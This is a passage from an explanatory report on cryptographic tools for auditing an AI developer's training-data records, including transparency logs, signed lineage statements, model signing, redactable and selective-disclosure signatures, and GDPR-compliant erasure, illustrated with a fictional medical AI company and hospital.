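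*RFC 9162*, the technical standard for these logs by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, defines two kinds of proof. An inclusion proof is a membership proof like the one for letter 5. A consistency proof shows that the log still contains everything it held earlier, in the same order. Suppose the log had four entries and the root h₁₋₄ when the auditor last looked, and now has eight entries. The keeper sends h₅₋₈, and the auditor checks that H(h₁₋₄ ‖ h₅₋₈) equals the new root. If the keeper had altered any of the first four entries, it could not find a value that passed the check. Other sizes can need a few more hashes (growing from three entries to seven takes four), but the proof for a log of a billion entries never needs more than 31.

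Laurie and colleagues acknowledge a gap in these proofs. A dishonest keeper can maintain two logs, each of which would pass every check on its own, and show them to different readers. Norvale could show Eastmoor a log in which it stopped using the hospital's letters in March, and show a regulator another in which it kept using them.

Readers can catch this only by comparing what they have seen. *Fortress* (2026) describes two common arrangements. Either the keeper posts each root on a bulletin board that everyone trusts, or readers pass roots to one another, which engineers call gossip. The paper proposes making gossip easier by using existing contacts, such as those between software publishers and their customers. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) analysed gossip formally and found that a dishonest keeper can still show an entry to a user while hiding it from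 the monitors who watch the log. Gossip can, however, expose the keeper as the culprit afterwards.

A stricter arrangement uses witnesses, outside parties that sign each new root. A witness remembers the last root it signed and signs a new one only if the keeper supplies a valid consistency proof. Suppose readers accept a root only if four of five witnesses have signed it. Two conflicting roots would need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to break the rule by signing both. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026), which applies similar methods to hardware tests, notes that a Merkle root alone does not stop a keeper from showing two histories, but witnesses do unless they collude.

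Witnesses suit private records because they see only hashes. A regulator, a patients' association and Eastmoor could all act as witnesses for Norvale's log without reading any of the letters.

### Linking a model to its data

Eastmoor wants to know which letters went into the model its patients use, so Norvale has to link its dataset commitment to the finished model. It can do this with a series of signed statements, each including the hashes of the statements it builds on.

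| Statement | Signer | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| A | Eastmoor Hospital | Root of the letters as delivered |
| B | Developer of the general model | Hash of the general model, version 3 |
| C | Norvale | Hash of A; cleaning code; root of the cleaned letters |
| D | Norvale | Hashes of B and C; training code and settings; hash of Norvale-Med 2.1 |
| E | Norvale's clinical safety lead | Hash of D; test result; approval for adult patients |

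An investigator can start at the approval and follow the hashes back to the hospital's letters. If Norvale rewrites statement C, its hash no longer matches the one in D, so Norvale would have to replace D and E as well. Putting all five statements in a witnessed log makes that replacement visible. The log needs only the statements' hashes, so Norvale can show the settings to an auditor without revealing them to anyone else.

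Writing such statements by hand would be tedious and prone to error. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a program that runs alongside the training software, hashes everything that goes in and comes out, and signs a record of each step. The program also uses sealed hardware to make false records harder to produce. In early tests on small language models, it lengthened training by less than 8%, though using it to train a large model across thousands of chips could be more difficult.

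A signature identifies who is responsible for a statement. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), treats each signed statement as a claim "as attested by identity A", whether it concerns a file's hash, how a developer made a model, or a test score. A signature can't prevent a false claim, but customers can stop trusting the signer if they discover one. The threat of losing trust probably deters a company with a reputation more than it deters someone uploading a model from a new anonymous account.

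### What model repositories sign today

Most people who download a model learn its history from a model card, which the publisher writes. Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that nothing prevents the publisher from lying in it. Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, has long let publishers sign their uploads, but studies from 2023 and 2024 found signatures on fewer than 2% of its models. One likely reason is that publishers had to manage their own signing keys.

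Newer tools remove that burden. With Sigstore, a signing service originally built for open-source software, a publisher logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft and receives a certificate that typically lasts ten minutes. The publisher signs the model's hash, discards the key and records the signature in a public transparency log, which returns an inclusion proof. Anyone who downloads the model can check the signature and the proof offline.

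The OpenSSF Model Signing format adapts digital signing to AI models, which often consist of many large files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single signed list of hashes that can cover a model's weights (its learned numbers), settings and datasets. Hashing takes up nearly all the processing time. On a powerful server, Meiklejohn and colleagues needed 1.5 seconds to hash and sign a 30-gigabyte model, and 32 minutes for Llama-3.1-405B, which is almost 2.3 terabytes. Signing took less than a second in both cases.

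More publishers are signing their models. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment by Google in which Kaggle, its site for sharing data and models, automatically signs a model under the uploader's identity during the upload. Users are further behind. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that operators still have to set up signature checks by hand for the models their servers download.

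These signatures mostly show who published a set of files and that the files haven't changed since. CoSAI ranks this as the lowest of three levels. The second links a model to the models and data it came from, and the third adds detailed claims about how the developer made it, which software can check against a customer's rules. In June 2025, fields for training-data sources were still only planned for the OpenSSF format. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of monitoring, audit logs and similar tools, and found many designs and prototypes but few tests in realistic use.

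Many users also run a different file from the one the original developer signed. Volunteers and companies publish compressed versions of large models, which store each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of such files. None recorded enough information for an outsider to reproduce the compressed file exactly, partly because the file format has no field for the software environment used to make the file.

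Even very small omissions can prevent others from reproducing a compressed model. Liu and Tsai examined four repositories that disclosed most of their inputs, but could not reproduce any of the commonly used compressed files from the published description. They then supplied two missing details: whether the compiler had merged certain multiplications and additions, which slightly changes the rounding, and how strongly the publisher had compressed each part of some models. This allowed them to reproduce seven of eight files exactly on one type of processor and five on another. A signed statement about compression should therefore include the original weights, the compression recipe, the calibration data (statistics that guide the compression) and the software environment.

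Repeating the compression would reveal a hidden instruction that a publisher added to the compressed file, but not one that a developer planted in the original model, because compression would preserve it even when done correctly. The checker also needs a full copy of the original weights, so the method works for openly published models, but a company that keeps its weights secret would have to give an auditor access to them.

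### What names, sizes and dates reveal

Hashing a record's contents can still leave its length visible. In a hospital, the length might reveal whether the record contains a scan or a brief note. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) therefore makes every record the same size. Each record describes one event, such as a model's reading of a scan, and consists of a fixed number of hashes, usually eight to twelve. The hashes cover details such as the inputs, outputs, model version and link to earlier records. The program that creates the record then signs it.

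With twelve hashes of 32 bytes and a typical signature of 64 bytes, a record takes

12 × 32 + 64 = 448 bytes,

whether the event involved one sentence or a thousand images. On one processor thread, Kao's prototype produced 35,000 records a second, at 28.4 microseconds each, and on 16 cores it produced 280,000. Kao estimates that a million records with some additional metadata would take up a few gigabytes. The tests used randomly generated events, and Kao works for a company that has applied for patents on parts of the system, but the speeds are plausible, since each record needs only a few hashes and one signature. A hospital chatbot would come nowhere near these limits.

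Making the records a uniform size hides the length of an event's data, and therefore part of what kind of event it was, but not how many events there were or when they happened. The basic design does not salt its hashes, so someone could guess fields with few possible values, such as the model version. Kao leaves these choices to whoever sets up the system and warns that poor ones could undermine privacy. An auditor needs the event itself to recompute the hashes, so the hospital still has to store and protect the original, sensitive log alongside the small records.

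Kao also proves a property called "non-equivocation", meaning that two different hash chains cannot end in the same link. Despite its name, this property does not stop a keeper from giving each reader a different chain with a different last link, so the design needs outside witnesses as much as any other log does.

Records of data and lineage reveal things in similar ways:

- **Names.** A statement signed by Eastmoor identifies Norvale's supplier. A Sigstore certificate also puts the account that signed a model into a public log, where it may identify an employee.
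- **Sizes.** A membership proof of 30 hashes in a standard tree shows that the dataset has between about half a billion and a billion records. This is far more precise than the broad ranges in the AI Act's public summary.
- **Dates.** If Norvale logs each training run as it happens, rivals can see how often it trains and may be able to predict its next release.
- **Matching hashes.** If Norvale publishes a plain hash of a dataset that others can download, a rival can hash its own copy and confirm that Norvale used it.

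Norvale can reduce most of these leaks cheaply. It can replace names with random identifiers, salt the hashes of whole datasets, fill the tree with dummy entries and publish one root a week. Kao reports that publishing in batches also cuts the cost of anchoring records in an outside log by a factor of 10 to 100. But a weekly root proves only that an entry existed by the end of that week, so it may not tell an investigator whether Norvale approved a model before or after an accident in the same week. Dummy entries also make it harder for an auditor to check how many letters the real dataset contained.

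The OpenSSF format allows a private log, which would hide more, but would also exclude members of the public who might notice something suspicious. Norvale could keep the entries private and have outside witnesses sign the roots, which would protect its secrets and still prevent it from rewriting the log. Outsiders could not search this log for statements made in their name, the way a bank can search a public log for false certificates, so Norvale would have to answer their queries one at a time.

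### What a valid record can leave out

Suppose Norvale also trains its model on 2,000 letters from another hospital without permission, but builds the tree from Eastmoor's letters alone, signs the root and puts it in a witnessed log. Every membership and consistency proof still succeeds. Norvale could also commit to a harmless dataset that it never used. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which proposes a hash-chained ledger for training, notes that such a ledger establishes the integrity of the records but does not prove that the developer carried out the training correctly.

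As a remedy, *OVIG* (2026) proposes that before training, a model's owner publish the roots of the starting model and the dataset, the number of training steps, and rules such as when to stop. This prevents the owner from designing a convenient dataset after a complaint arrives. It also gives an auditor a precise description to test, either by repeating parts of the training or by asking for a mathematical proof that the training followed it.

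The commitment alone has two weaknesses. A timestamp shows that the root existed by a certain date, but not that training started later, so Norvale could train in May, commit in June and claim to have trained in July. Norvale could also commit to several datasets and later reveal whichever suits it best. Requiring developers to publish every commitment in one public log under their own names would help with the second problem, since an auditor could ask Norvale to account for each one.

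Records held by other parties can expose some omissions. Eastmoor knows how many letters it delivered, and a cloud provider knows how much computing time Norvale bought, which may be more than the recorded training runs would need. A device that monitors traffic in a data centre could provide another such record. In Zhao's example, the mail gateway similarly showed an email that was missing from the agent's own log. But each record covers only what its holder supplied or observed. The hospital cannot tell that Norvale also used someone else's letters, and to spot a discrepancy, the cloud provider would have to know how much computing the declared training should have taken.

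Spoczynski and colleagues expect automatic recording to reveal undeclared data too, because their program records everything that enters the training software. This should catch an engineer who forgets to declare a dataset they added. But a developer determined to cheat could train on other machines, where the program isn't running, or mix the extra letters into the dataset before the program first records it.

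Data preparation is a weak point even when everyone is honest. Balan and colleagues found in 2025 that existing systems could not fully verify the stage at which developers extract and clean their data, and that nobody had yet built a pipeline that was verifiable from start to finish. In Norvale's case, the weak point is between statements A and C, because Eastmoor commits to the letters as delivered, while Norvale trains on letters without names and addresses. An auditor would ordinarily have to compare the two versions to confirm that each cleaned letter came from a genuine one, and would then see the names and addresses that Norvale removed to protect the patients.

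## Redactable signatures and selective disclosure

If Eastmoor Hospital signs each letter in separate parts, Norvale can remove the patients' names and addresses, and an auditor can still confirm that the rest came from the hospital. Removing this text would invalidate an ordinary signature, so Norvale would have to show the auditor the full letters or an unsigned extract.

A redactable signature stays valid after someone removes permitted parts of the signed document. It is one way to provide selective disclosure, which means showing an auditor part of a record and proving that it belongs to the original, while hiding the rest. *Content Extraction Signatures* (Steinfeld, Bull and Zheng, 2002) introduced this kind of signature, and Johnson, Molnar, Song and Wagner proposed a similar scheme at about the same time.

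### Signing a record in parts

Suppose Eastmoor checks and signs Norvale's training-data entry for letter 4417. The entry has six parts: the item, source, licence, collection date, filters and the patient's date of birth. Norvale later wants to show the entry to an auditor without the date of birth.

1. Eastmoor draws a separate random salt for each part and hashes the two together: hᵢ = H(saltᵢ ‖ partᵢ).
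2. It combines the six hashes in order, top = H(h₁ ‖ h₂ ‖ … ‖ h₆), and signs the result.
3. It gives Norvale the entry, the salts and the signature.
4. Norvale makes a copy for the auditor, in which h₆ replaces the date of birth and its salt.
5. The auditor hashes the five visible parts with their salts, adds h₆, computes the top value and checks Eastmoor's signature on it.

The check succeeds, although the auditor never sees the date and cannot guess it without the sixth salt. Besides the visible text, the auditor's copy contains five salts of 16 bytes, one hash of 32 bytes and a typical signature of 64 bytes:

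5 × 16 + 32 + 64 = 176 bytes.

Deciding where to divide a document is harder than hashing it. If Eastmoor treats each sentence of a letter as one part, Norvale can remove a name only by removing the whole sentence, which may also contain the diagnosis. If each word is a part, Norvale can remove the name alone, but the gap shows how many words the name had. A letter of 500 words would then need 8,000 bytes of salts, or 0.8 gigabytes for 100,000 letters, which Norvale could easily store.

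Redactable signatures only allow text to be removed. Replacing each name with a pseudonym requires a sanitizable signature, which lets a party chosen by the signer rewrite certain parts of the document. This is riskier because the chosen party may be dishonest. *Non-Interactive Public Accountability for Sanitizable Signatures* (Brzuska, Pöhls and Samelin, 2012) describes a party who is allowed to replace names in a hospital's signed medical records and swaps the names of two patients. Doctors might then treat each patient using the other's record. With a redactable signature, any text that remains is exactly what the hospital signed.

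### Three security games

Cryptographers define what a redactable signature must achieve through imagined games between an attacker and a tester who holds the signing key. *A General Framework for Redactable Signatures and New Constructions* (Derler, Pöhls and colleagues, 2015) gives versions of these games that apply to any kind of document.

In the unforgeability game, the attacker can have the tester sign as many documents as it likes. It wins if it produces a valid signature on a document that the tester did not sign and that is not a permitted redaction of one the tester did sign. A scheme is unforgeable if no realistic attacker has more than a negligible chance of winning. Norvale therefore cannot take a generous licence from one signed entry and attach it to the letter in another.

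The privacy game tests whether the removed text stays hidden. The attacker submits two entries that become identical after redaction, for example because they differ only in the date of birth. The tester tosses a coin to choose one of them, signs it, removes the date and returns the result. The attacker then guesses which entry it was. Blind guessing succeeds half the time, and in a private scheme no realistic attacker does noticeably better:

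Pr[correct guess] ≤ 1/2 + a negligible amount.

The salted hashes meet this standard, but plain ones would not.

Transparency, in this technical sense, means that a reader cannot tell whether anyone removed anything. To test for this, an attacker submits an entry and names the part to remove. The tester flips a coin to decide whether to sign the full entry and then redact it, or to delete the part first and sign the shorter entry. The attacker has to guess which happened. Norvale's copy fails this test because h₆ appears where the date was.

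Transparency implies privacy. A signature made after the deletion cannot contain anything about the deleted text, so a redacted copy that looks the same as one signed after the deletion cannot reveal anything about that text either. A scheme can be private without being transparent, as the salted hashes are.

### Why an auditor should want to see the gaps

Derler and colleagues regard transparency as important because, they argue, a scheme that shows where someone removed text defeats the purpose of protecting privacy. This is true when the gap itself is revealing. If Eastmoor's entries have a field for psychiatric history only when a patient has one, an auditor who sees a hash in that position learns almost as much as from the field itself.

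In an audit, however, transparency can help the company conceal misconduct. The licence for letter 4417 allows "training of medical software only, no onward sharing". If Eastmoor signed the two halves as separate parts, Norvale could remove the second half and show the auditor a licence that seems to permit sharing. Under a transparent scheme, the shortened licence would still carry a valid hospital signature and show no sign of the cut. With salted hashes, the auditor would see that something was missing after "only" and could ask what it was.

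Transparency also weakens a signature as legal evidence. Brzuska and colleagues argue that a sanitizable signature can match the evidential value of an ordinary one only if a reader can immediately detect every change and hold a single person accountable for it. They were writing about an EU directive that has since been replaced, but a court would have good reason to ask the same of a redacted training record. They also point out that transparency is sometimes useless. A hospital accountant who receives a patient's record with empty medical fields knows that someone emptied them, even if the signature doesn't reveal it.

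An auditor should therefore usually ask for a scheme that is private but not transparent. Eastmoor can prevent the visible gaps from revealing information by giving every entry the same fields and filling unused ones with a standard value. A hidden psychiatric field then doesn't show whether it was used, because every entry has one.

### Who may remove what

In the basic scheme, anyone who holds a copy can remove more parts of it. Norvale could hide the licence as easily as the date of birth, and an auditor could pass on only the parts that make Norvale look bad.

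The simplest remedy is for the signer to set rules. The design by Steinfeld and colleagues already let the signer specify what others may extract. Eastmoor could sign the top value together with a rule that only part 6 may be removed, and the auditor's software would reject a copy with any other part missing. The framework of Derler and colleagues also covers dependencies between parts, so Eastmoor could require anyone who shows the first half of the licence to show the second. The framework can also let one redactor lock a part so that later redactors cannot remove it.

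A signer can also limit who redacts. Derler and colleagues propose that the signer give designated redactors extra information that makes redaction possible or more efficient. BSI's *Information security redaction of authentic data*, part of an international standard, similarly describes mechanisms that use a redaction key, whose holder must stay within limits set at signing.

*A t-out-of-n Redactable Signature Scheme* (Tezuka, Su and Tanaka, 2022) describes a scheme in which each of n redactors holds a key, and a part of a signed document can be removed only if at least t of them choose to remove it. Its example is a group of government officers who vote on which parts of a secret document to withhold from a citizen, and a dishonest chair who ignores the vote. Norvale, Eastmoor and a patients' association could use the scheme with n = 3 and t = 2, so that Norvale could not remove anything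 unless one of the others agreed.

This arrangement would have two drawbacks in an audit. All three redactors have to see the full entry, so the patients' association would read the date of birth. The scheme is also transparent, meaning that the auditor could not tell that anything had been removed, and it hides the redactors' identities from the auditor.

An accountable scheme ties each redaction to the party who made it. In *Accountable Redactable Signatures*, Pöhls and Samelin build such a scheme by combining a redactable signature with a sanitizable one. Depending on the components, the scheme offers either transparency or public accountability, which lets any reader identify the responsible party without asking the signer. Public accountability is clearly preferable for a training record.

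### Signature sizes

Hiding the gaps takes a lot of space. *Redactable Signature with Compactness from Set-Commitment* (Tezuka and Tanaka, 2022) compares nine schemes by formulas for their size. The table adds the basic scheme and converts some of these formulas into bytes, assuming 384 bytes per number in schemes based on RSA, an older kind of cryptography, and 48 or 96 bytes per number in schemes based on elliptic curves. It leaves out small items such as document numbers.

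| Scheme | Signature for 6 parts | Signature for 1,000 parts | Transparent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salted hashes, one ordinary signature | 160 bytes | 16 kilobytes | No |
| A short signature on each part, merged into one | 336 bytes | 48 kilobytes | No |
| Derler and colleagues, parts in any order | 3 kilobytes | 385 kilobytes | Yes |
| Derler and colleagues, parts in fixed order | 11 kilobytes | 193 megabytes | Yes |
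| Tezuka and Tanaka | about 500 bytes | about 500 bytes | No |

The scheme takes 193 megabytes because it needs roughly one number for every pair of parts to fix their order without revealing their positions. A letter is useless with its words out of order, so Eastmoor could not use the smaller version, which does not fix the order, for text. It could use that version for an entry whose parts carry labels such as "licence".

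Tezuka and Tanaka wanted signatures that stay small however long the document is, so that a government can store many of them on a remote server. But their public key grows with the number of parts in the document and would be about 144 kilobytes for 1,000 parts. Another scheme in their comparison, by Sanders, has signatures of only 288 bytes, but anyone who wants to redact a document of 1,000 parts needs a public key of about 24 megabytes. Both schemes permit only one round of redaction, so an auditor could not shorten Norvale's copy further before giving it to a court.

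The salted hashes seem good enough for most training records. They need no unusual mathematics, and 16 kilobytes is not much for a document with a thousand parts.

### SD-JWT and BBS

The salted-hash method has become an internet standard. Fett, Yasuda and Campbell (2025), in *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, define a format called SD-JWT, mainly for digital identity documents. An authority might sign a document with a person's name, address and date of birth, and the person could then show one website only the address and another only the date of birth. The signer decides which fields the person may hide. The standard forbids hiding anything needed to judge whether the document is valid, such as who issued it and when it expires.

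Norvale's entry would fit this format easily, but some features that protect the holder of an identity document would get in an auditor's way:

- **Lists.** Suppose an entry lists three sources and Norvale discloses two. Standard software ignores the hidden one and outputs a list of two, which looks complete. The auditor would have to count the hashes in the signed file itself.
- **Decoys.** The signer may add hashes that correspond to nothing, so that readers cannot count the hidden fields. After that, even the signed file does not show how much is missing.
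- **Field names.** The format hides a field's name along with its value. An auditor cannot tell whether Norvale withheld a date of birth or a licence.

Eastmoor could avoid these problems by using no decoys and leaving the source and licence permanently visible. It could also sign a visible list of all field names, so the auditor would know what kind of information was removed at each gap.

Anyone who receives a copy can remove more fields before passing it on, and the original signature remains valid. With SD-JWT's optional key binding, the holder signs the exact selection of fields together with the name of the intended reader. Norvale could not then deny having shown the auditor a field, and the auditor could not omit one without detection when reporting to a regulator.

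Copies of the same SD-JWT are also easy to match, since each contains the same signature. If Norvale showed a researcher the diagnosis in a record and a billing inspector the date of birth, the two could compare signatures and link the diagnosis to the date of birth. Fett and colleagues suggest issuing several signed copies with fresh salts and using a different one for each reader. This prevents readers from matching their copies, but a reader who cooperates with the signer can still identify the record.

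BBS signatures solve the matching problem with zero-knowledge proofs. *The BBS Signature Scheme* (Kalos, Whitehead and Lodder, 2025) explains how a signer makes one signature of constant size on many separate messages. The signature is 80 bytes long, according to the documentation of BaseID, a software project for digital identity. The holder shows a reader the chosen messages and a proof that it has a valid signature on them and on some hidden ones, but never the signature itself. Each proof looks different, even for the same record. In the usual version, a proof is 272 bytes long plus 32 for each hidden message, so an auditor can still work out how many messages are hidden.

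However, an auditor may need to tell whether two proofs are for the same licence. If Norvale has to show that 1,000 letters had valid licences, it could prove the same valid licence 1,000 times, and the auditor would see 1,000 different proofs. Disclosing each letter's item number would prevent this. *BBS per Verifier Linkability* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026) proposes an extension for readers who need to recognise repeated proofs. BBS itself was still a draft at the IRTF, a research body for internet technology, in the first half of 2026.

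### Redaction in C2PA

C2PA, a standard for recording the history of photographs, videos and other media, handles redaction in a way that would suit audits better. A C2PA file contains signed records called manifests, each containing statements about details such as a photograph's location or edits. A newspaper may want to publish a photograph without revealing the photographer's location.

The Content Authenticity Initiative, which publishes software for the standard, says that the program that removes a statement replaces it with zeros so that readers can tell a deliberate removal from a damaged file. A manifest cannot redact its own statements. The removal has to appear in a new manifest, as C2PA's guidance also says, which leaves a record of it. Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.83.0*, the manual for a programming library, shows an example where the new manifest identifies the removed statement and includes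 the reason for its removal, which is that it contained personal data.

Nobody may redact statements about actions, such as edits. Norvale could adopt the same division by making patients' details removable and its own decisions permanent. This would be harder in practice, because the entry for an action may name the employee who took it. C2PA's guidance also mentions the option of encrypting a statement, which would suit details that most readers should not see but an accident investigator might need later.

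C2PA's statements about AI training concern whether others may use a picture to train AI, not what a developer actually used. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions*, a separate set of statements from a group called CAWG has replaced the original ones.

It is unclear whether any AI developer uses redactable signatures, SD-JWT or BBS for its training records. SD-JWT is a finished standard, but it was built for identity documents, and the working software for C2PA redaction was built for media. The threshold and accountable schemes are published designs whose examples come from government files and hospital records. Kao's constant-size records for medical AI are fairly close to the basic construction but lack the salts. Norvale's redactable training entry therefore illustrates a plausible use of existing tools, not current practice.

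### When the audited company chooses what to hide

Norvale decides what to remove from the auditor's copy, and it has the most to lose from an unfavourable audit. The signature proves that the visible text is genuine, but a selection of genuine statements can mislead. Norvale could show every approval of a model and hide an engineer's written objection.

Rules set by the signer work well for records that come from someone else. Eastmoor has no reason to help Norvale hide a licence, so it can forbid its removal from the record. But Norvale signs its own lineage records, so it could give itself permission to remove failed test results. To prevent this, a regulator would have to publish a list of fields that every developer must leave visible. Such a list works well for dates and test results, which have predictable places in a record, but less well for an engineer's free-text comments, where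 an important warning and a patient's name may appear in the same sentence.

An auditor who sees a gap can ask about it, but Norvale supplies the answer. If Norvale labels the gap "personal data", the auditor cannot tell from the hash whether the label is true. Norvale could support the label with a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden value is, for example, a date between 1900 and 2025. Proving that a paragraph contains nothing relevant to an investigation is much harder, because someone must first define relevance precisely enough for a program to check.

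The auditor can also choose some gaps at random and require Norvale to open them in a confidential setting. The hash already in the auditor's copy prevents Norvale from substituting harmless text at that point. Suppose Norvale has redacted 1,000 entries and hidden something improper in 50 of them. If the auditor opens 60, the chance of finding at least one of the 50 is about

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

The auditor reads the private details of 60 patients instead of 1,000. But if Norvale has misused only one redaction, the same sample has a 6% chance of including it. Random checks are therefore good at catching habitual concealment but will usually miss a single hidden objection. To find one, the auditor would do better to open every redaction near the decision in question.

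Both kinds of check work only if failure to open a gap counts against Norvale. Otherwise it could claim to have lost the salt whenever the auditor picked an entry it wanted to hide. But Norvale may sometimes be legitimately unable to open a gap because it destroyed the salt when the patient asked it to delete the data.

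## Deleting personal data from a record that must not change

Suppose the patient in letter 4417 asks Norvale to erase the letter, and Norvale has no legal ground to refuse. If the letter is part of a hash chain, Norvale would have to remove it to comply with the GDPR, which would break the chain.

Norvale has to prepare for such requests before it writes the first entry. The EDPB warns in the final version of its blockchain guidelines, adopted in July 2026, that a company may have to delete the whole blockchain if it did not plan for deletion. This advice is useful for any log that links its entries by hashes, including one that a single company runs.

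### Keeping the letter outside the log

The simplest design puts only a salted hash of the letter in the log. Norvale keeps the letter and its salt in an ordinary database and deletes both when the patient asks. The chain still passes every check because the hash stays in the log. Without the salt, nobody can test guesses about the letter's contents against the hash.

The rest of the entry also remains after the deletion. If it shows "patient 88213" and "9 September, 10:02" in plain text, anyone with access to Eastmoor's calendar can work out who the patient was. Norvale should put the patient number inside the hash too, and record times no more precisely than an investigator needs.

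This design relies on everyone who held the salt to delete it. Copies may remain in Norvale's backups and in the files of an auditor to whom Norvale disclosed the entry. If the salt leaks, a short field such as the birth date becomes easy to guess again. Nobody could guess a whole letter, but someone who had kept both the letter and its salt could prove that the letter was in the log. Norvale needs a list of everyone who received a salt so that it can ask them to delete it.

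A different kind of commitment offers stronger protection. The EDPB says that if the scheme is "perfectly hiding", the commitment is useless once the company has deleted the data and the random value used with it. A common example is

C = gᵐ · yʳ

where g and y are public values, m is a number computed from the letter, and r is random. For any other letter there is some value of r that gives the same C. After Norvale deletes r, C fits every possible letter equally well, so even unlimited computing power could not reveal which one it was. A salted hash hides the letter only while the hash function remains secure.

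The integrity of this commitment depends on nobody being able to find the number x for which y = gˣ, because anyone who knew x could open C to a different letter.

### Crypto-erasure

Sometimes the log has to contain the text, for instance because several organisations keep copies and need to read them. Norvale can then encrypt each patient's entries with a separate key and build the hash chain from the encrypted text. It erases a patient's data by destroying that patient's key, a method called crypto-erasure. The patient's entries become unreadable in every copy of the log at once, including backups that Norvale cannot reach. Storing 100,000 keys of 32 bytes takes only 3.2 megabytes. An entry that concerns two people needs two keys, or a patient's request would also erase the doctor's part.

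Crypto-erasure leaves more behind than a hash does, because the encrypted text of a 500-word letter still contains the whole letter, which a 32-byte hash is too small to hold. If someone breaks the cipher in 2050, they can read the letter in any surviving copy of the log. The EDPB notes that even perfectly implemented encryption will be "overtaken by time" if a blockchain is kept indefinitely, and tells companies to consider future quantum computers.

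A leaked key has the same effect immediately, and Norvale cannot recall the copies of the log. Nobody can prove that they have destroyed the last copy of a key. If the keys are kept in a hardware module that never releases them, the patient has to trust fewer people, but still has to trust that Norvale set the module up properly.

The EDPB's advice is not entirely consistent. In one section of the guidelines, it recommends keyed hashes as evidence that data existed, but in another it advises against putting encrypted or hashed personal data on a blockchain, because erasing it there is often difficult. It clearly prefers keeping the data itself off the blockchain, however, and that seems right for most audit logs.

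### Deletion notices

After Norvale destroys the letter and salt, an auditor will find a hash that Norvale can no longer open. Norvale can explain this by adding a deletion notice to the end of the log. The notice gives the number of the old entry, the date, the legal ground and the person who approved the deletion. Adding this notice leaves the log intact.

The notice alone does not erase the data, so for erasure Norvale must also destroy it. By contrast, when a person exercises the right to have an error corrected, the EDPB says that a later entry cancelling the earlier one can sometimes be enough, although the earlier entry still appears.

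An auditor should not take Norvale's word for why an entry was erased. If the patient sent the request through Eastmoor, the hospital can sign the deletion notice as well. The auditor can also check the number and timing of deletions. Two a week are probably genuine, but 300 in the week before an audit would need explaining. If a copy of the salt and letter survives, its holder can show what the erased entry contained, which might expose a dishonest deletion but would also reveal the patient's private information.

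Deletion notices are also records about people. A notice that names a patient reveals that the patient wanted something removed, and its date may suggest why. Norvale should identify each deleted entry only by its number and publish the notices in batches.

### Chameleon hashes

A chameleon hash lets the holder of a secret key replace an entry without changing its hash. *Efficient and Fine-grained Redactable Blockchain Supporting Accountability and Updating Policies* (2022) defines it by five procedures: setting parameters, creating keys, hashing, checking, and adapting. The adapting procedure takes the secret key, the old entry with its random number, and the new entry. It produces a new random number that gives the new entry the old hash.

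The formula for C above becomes a simple chameleon hash if someone knows x. Since y = gˣ, the hash depends only on m + x·r. To replace m with m′, the key holder calculates

r′ = r + (m − m′) / x.

For example, suppose x = 3, m = 4 and r = 2, so that m + x·r = 10. To change m from 4 to 1, the key holder replaces r with r′ = 3, because 1 + 3 × 3 is also 10. Real systems use enormous numbers and do the division modulo a prime. Anyone who saw both versions could calculate x = (4 − 1) / (3 − 2) = 3 and rewrite entries too, so practical schemes use more complicated formulas.

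An updated copy of the log contains nothing of the old entry. But *GDPR-Compliant Use of Blockchain for Secure Usage Logs* (2021) points out that any computer in the network can copy an entry before applying the change, and concludes that the method gives no effective privacy guarantee. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Tension between the GDPR and Public* (2022) finds it "highly questionable" whether such a change counts as deletion under the GDPR, and reports the criticism that relying on a trusted key holder defeats the purpose of a blockchain.

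That criticism is even stronger for an audit log. If Norvale held the key, it could rewrite the licence for letter 4417 as easily as it could remove the patient's name. *Redactable Blockchain Solutions for IoT* (2024) describes later designs that restrict the key by tying rewriting to an access policy, letting an authority revoke keys, or distributing control of the key. Anyone who found a leaked key could still rewrite the log, whereas a leaked salt exposes one entry. Destroying a commitment's salt protects the patient about as well without letting anyone rewrite the log, so an auditor has little reason to accept a chameleon hash.

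### Whether the surviving hash is personal data

If the hash that remains in the log is still personal data, Norvale has not finished erasing the person's data. Whether it is depends partly on whose point of view the hash is judged from, a question the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without telling the writers that it would. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a summary for the press, the Court held that pseudonymised data is not personal data "in all cases and for every person". It may be personal for the SRB, which can identify the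 writers, but not for a recipient that cannot. But the SRB's duty to inform the writers depended on its own position when it collected the comments, so it should have told them about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted in July, apply the ruling to anonymous data in general. A company asks whether each relevant holder of the data could identify someone by means that holder is reasonably likely to use. The chance of identification must be insignificant, though not necessarily zero. The draft offers three tests: whether a person's record is unique, whether anyone can link it to other data, and whether it allows a specific and meaningful conclusion about that person. Data is anonymous if none of these is true, and needs further analysis if any is.

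On the looser reading, the hash of letter 4417 can be personal data for Norvale, which holds the salt, and anonymous for a patients' association that acts as a witness and sees only the hash. The association would then have no GDPR duties for the hash. The law firm Garrigues notes that, as a result of the ruling, a recipient that cannot identify anyone may be unable to answer a request for erasure. The patient would have to send the request to Norvale.

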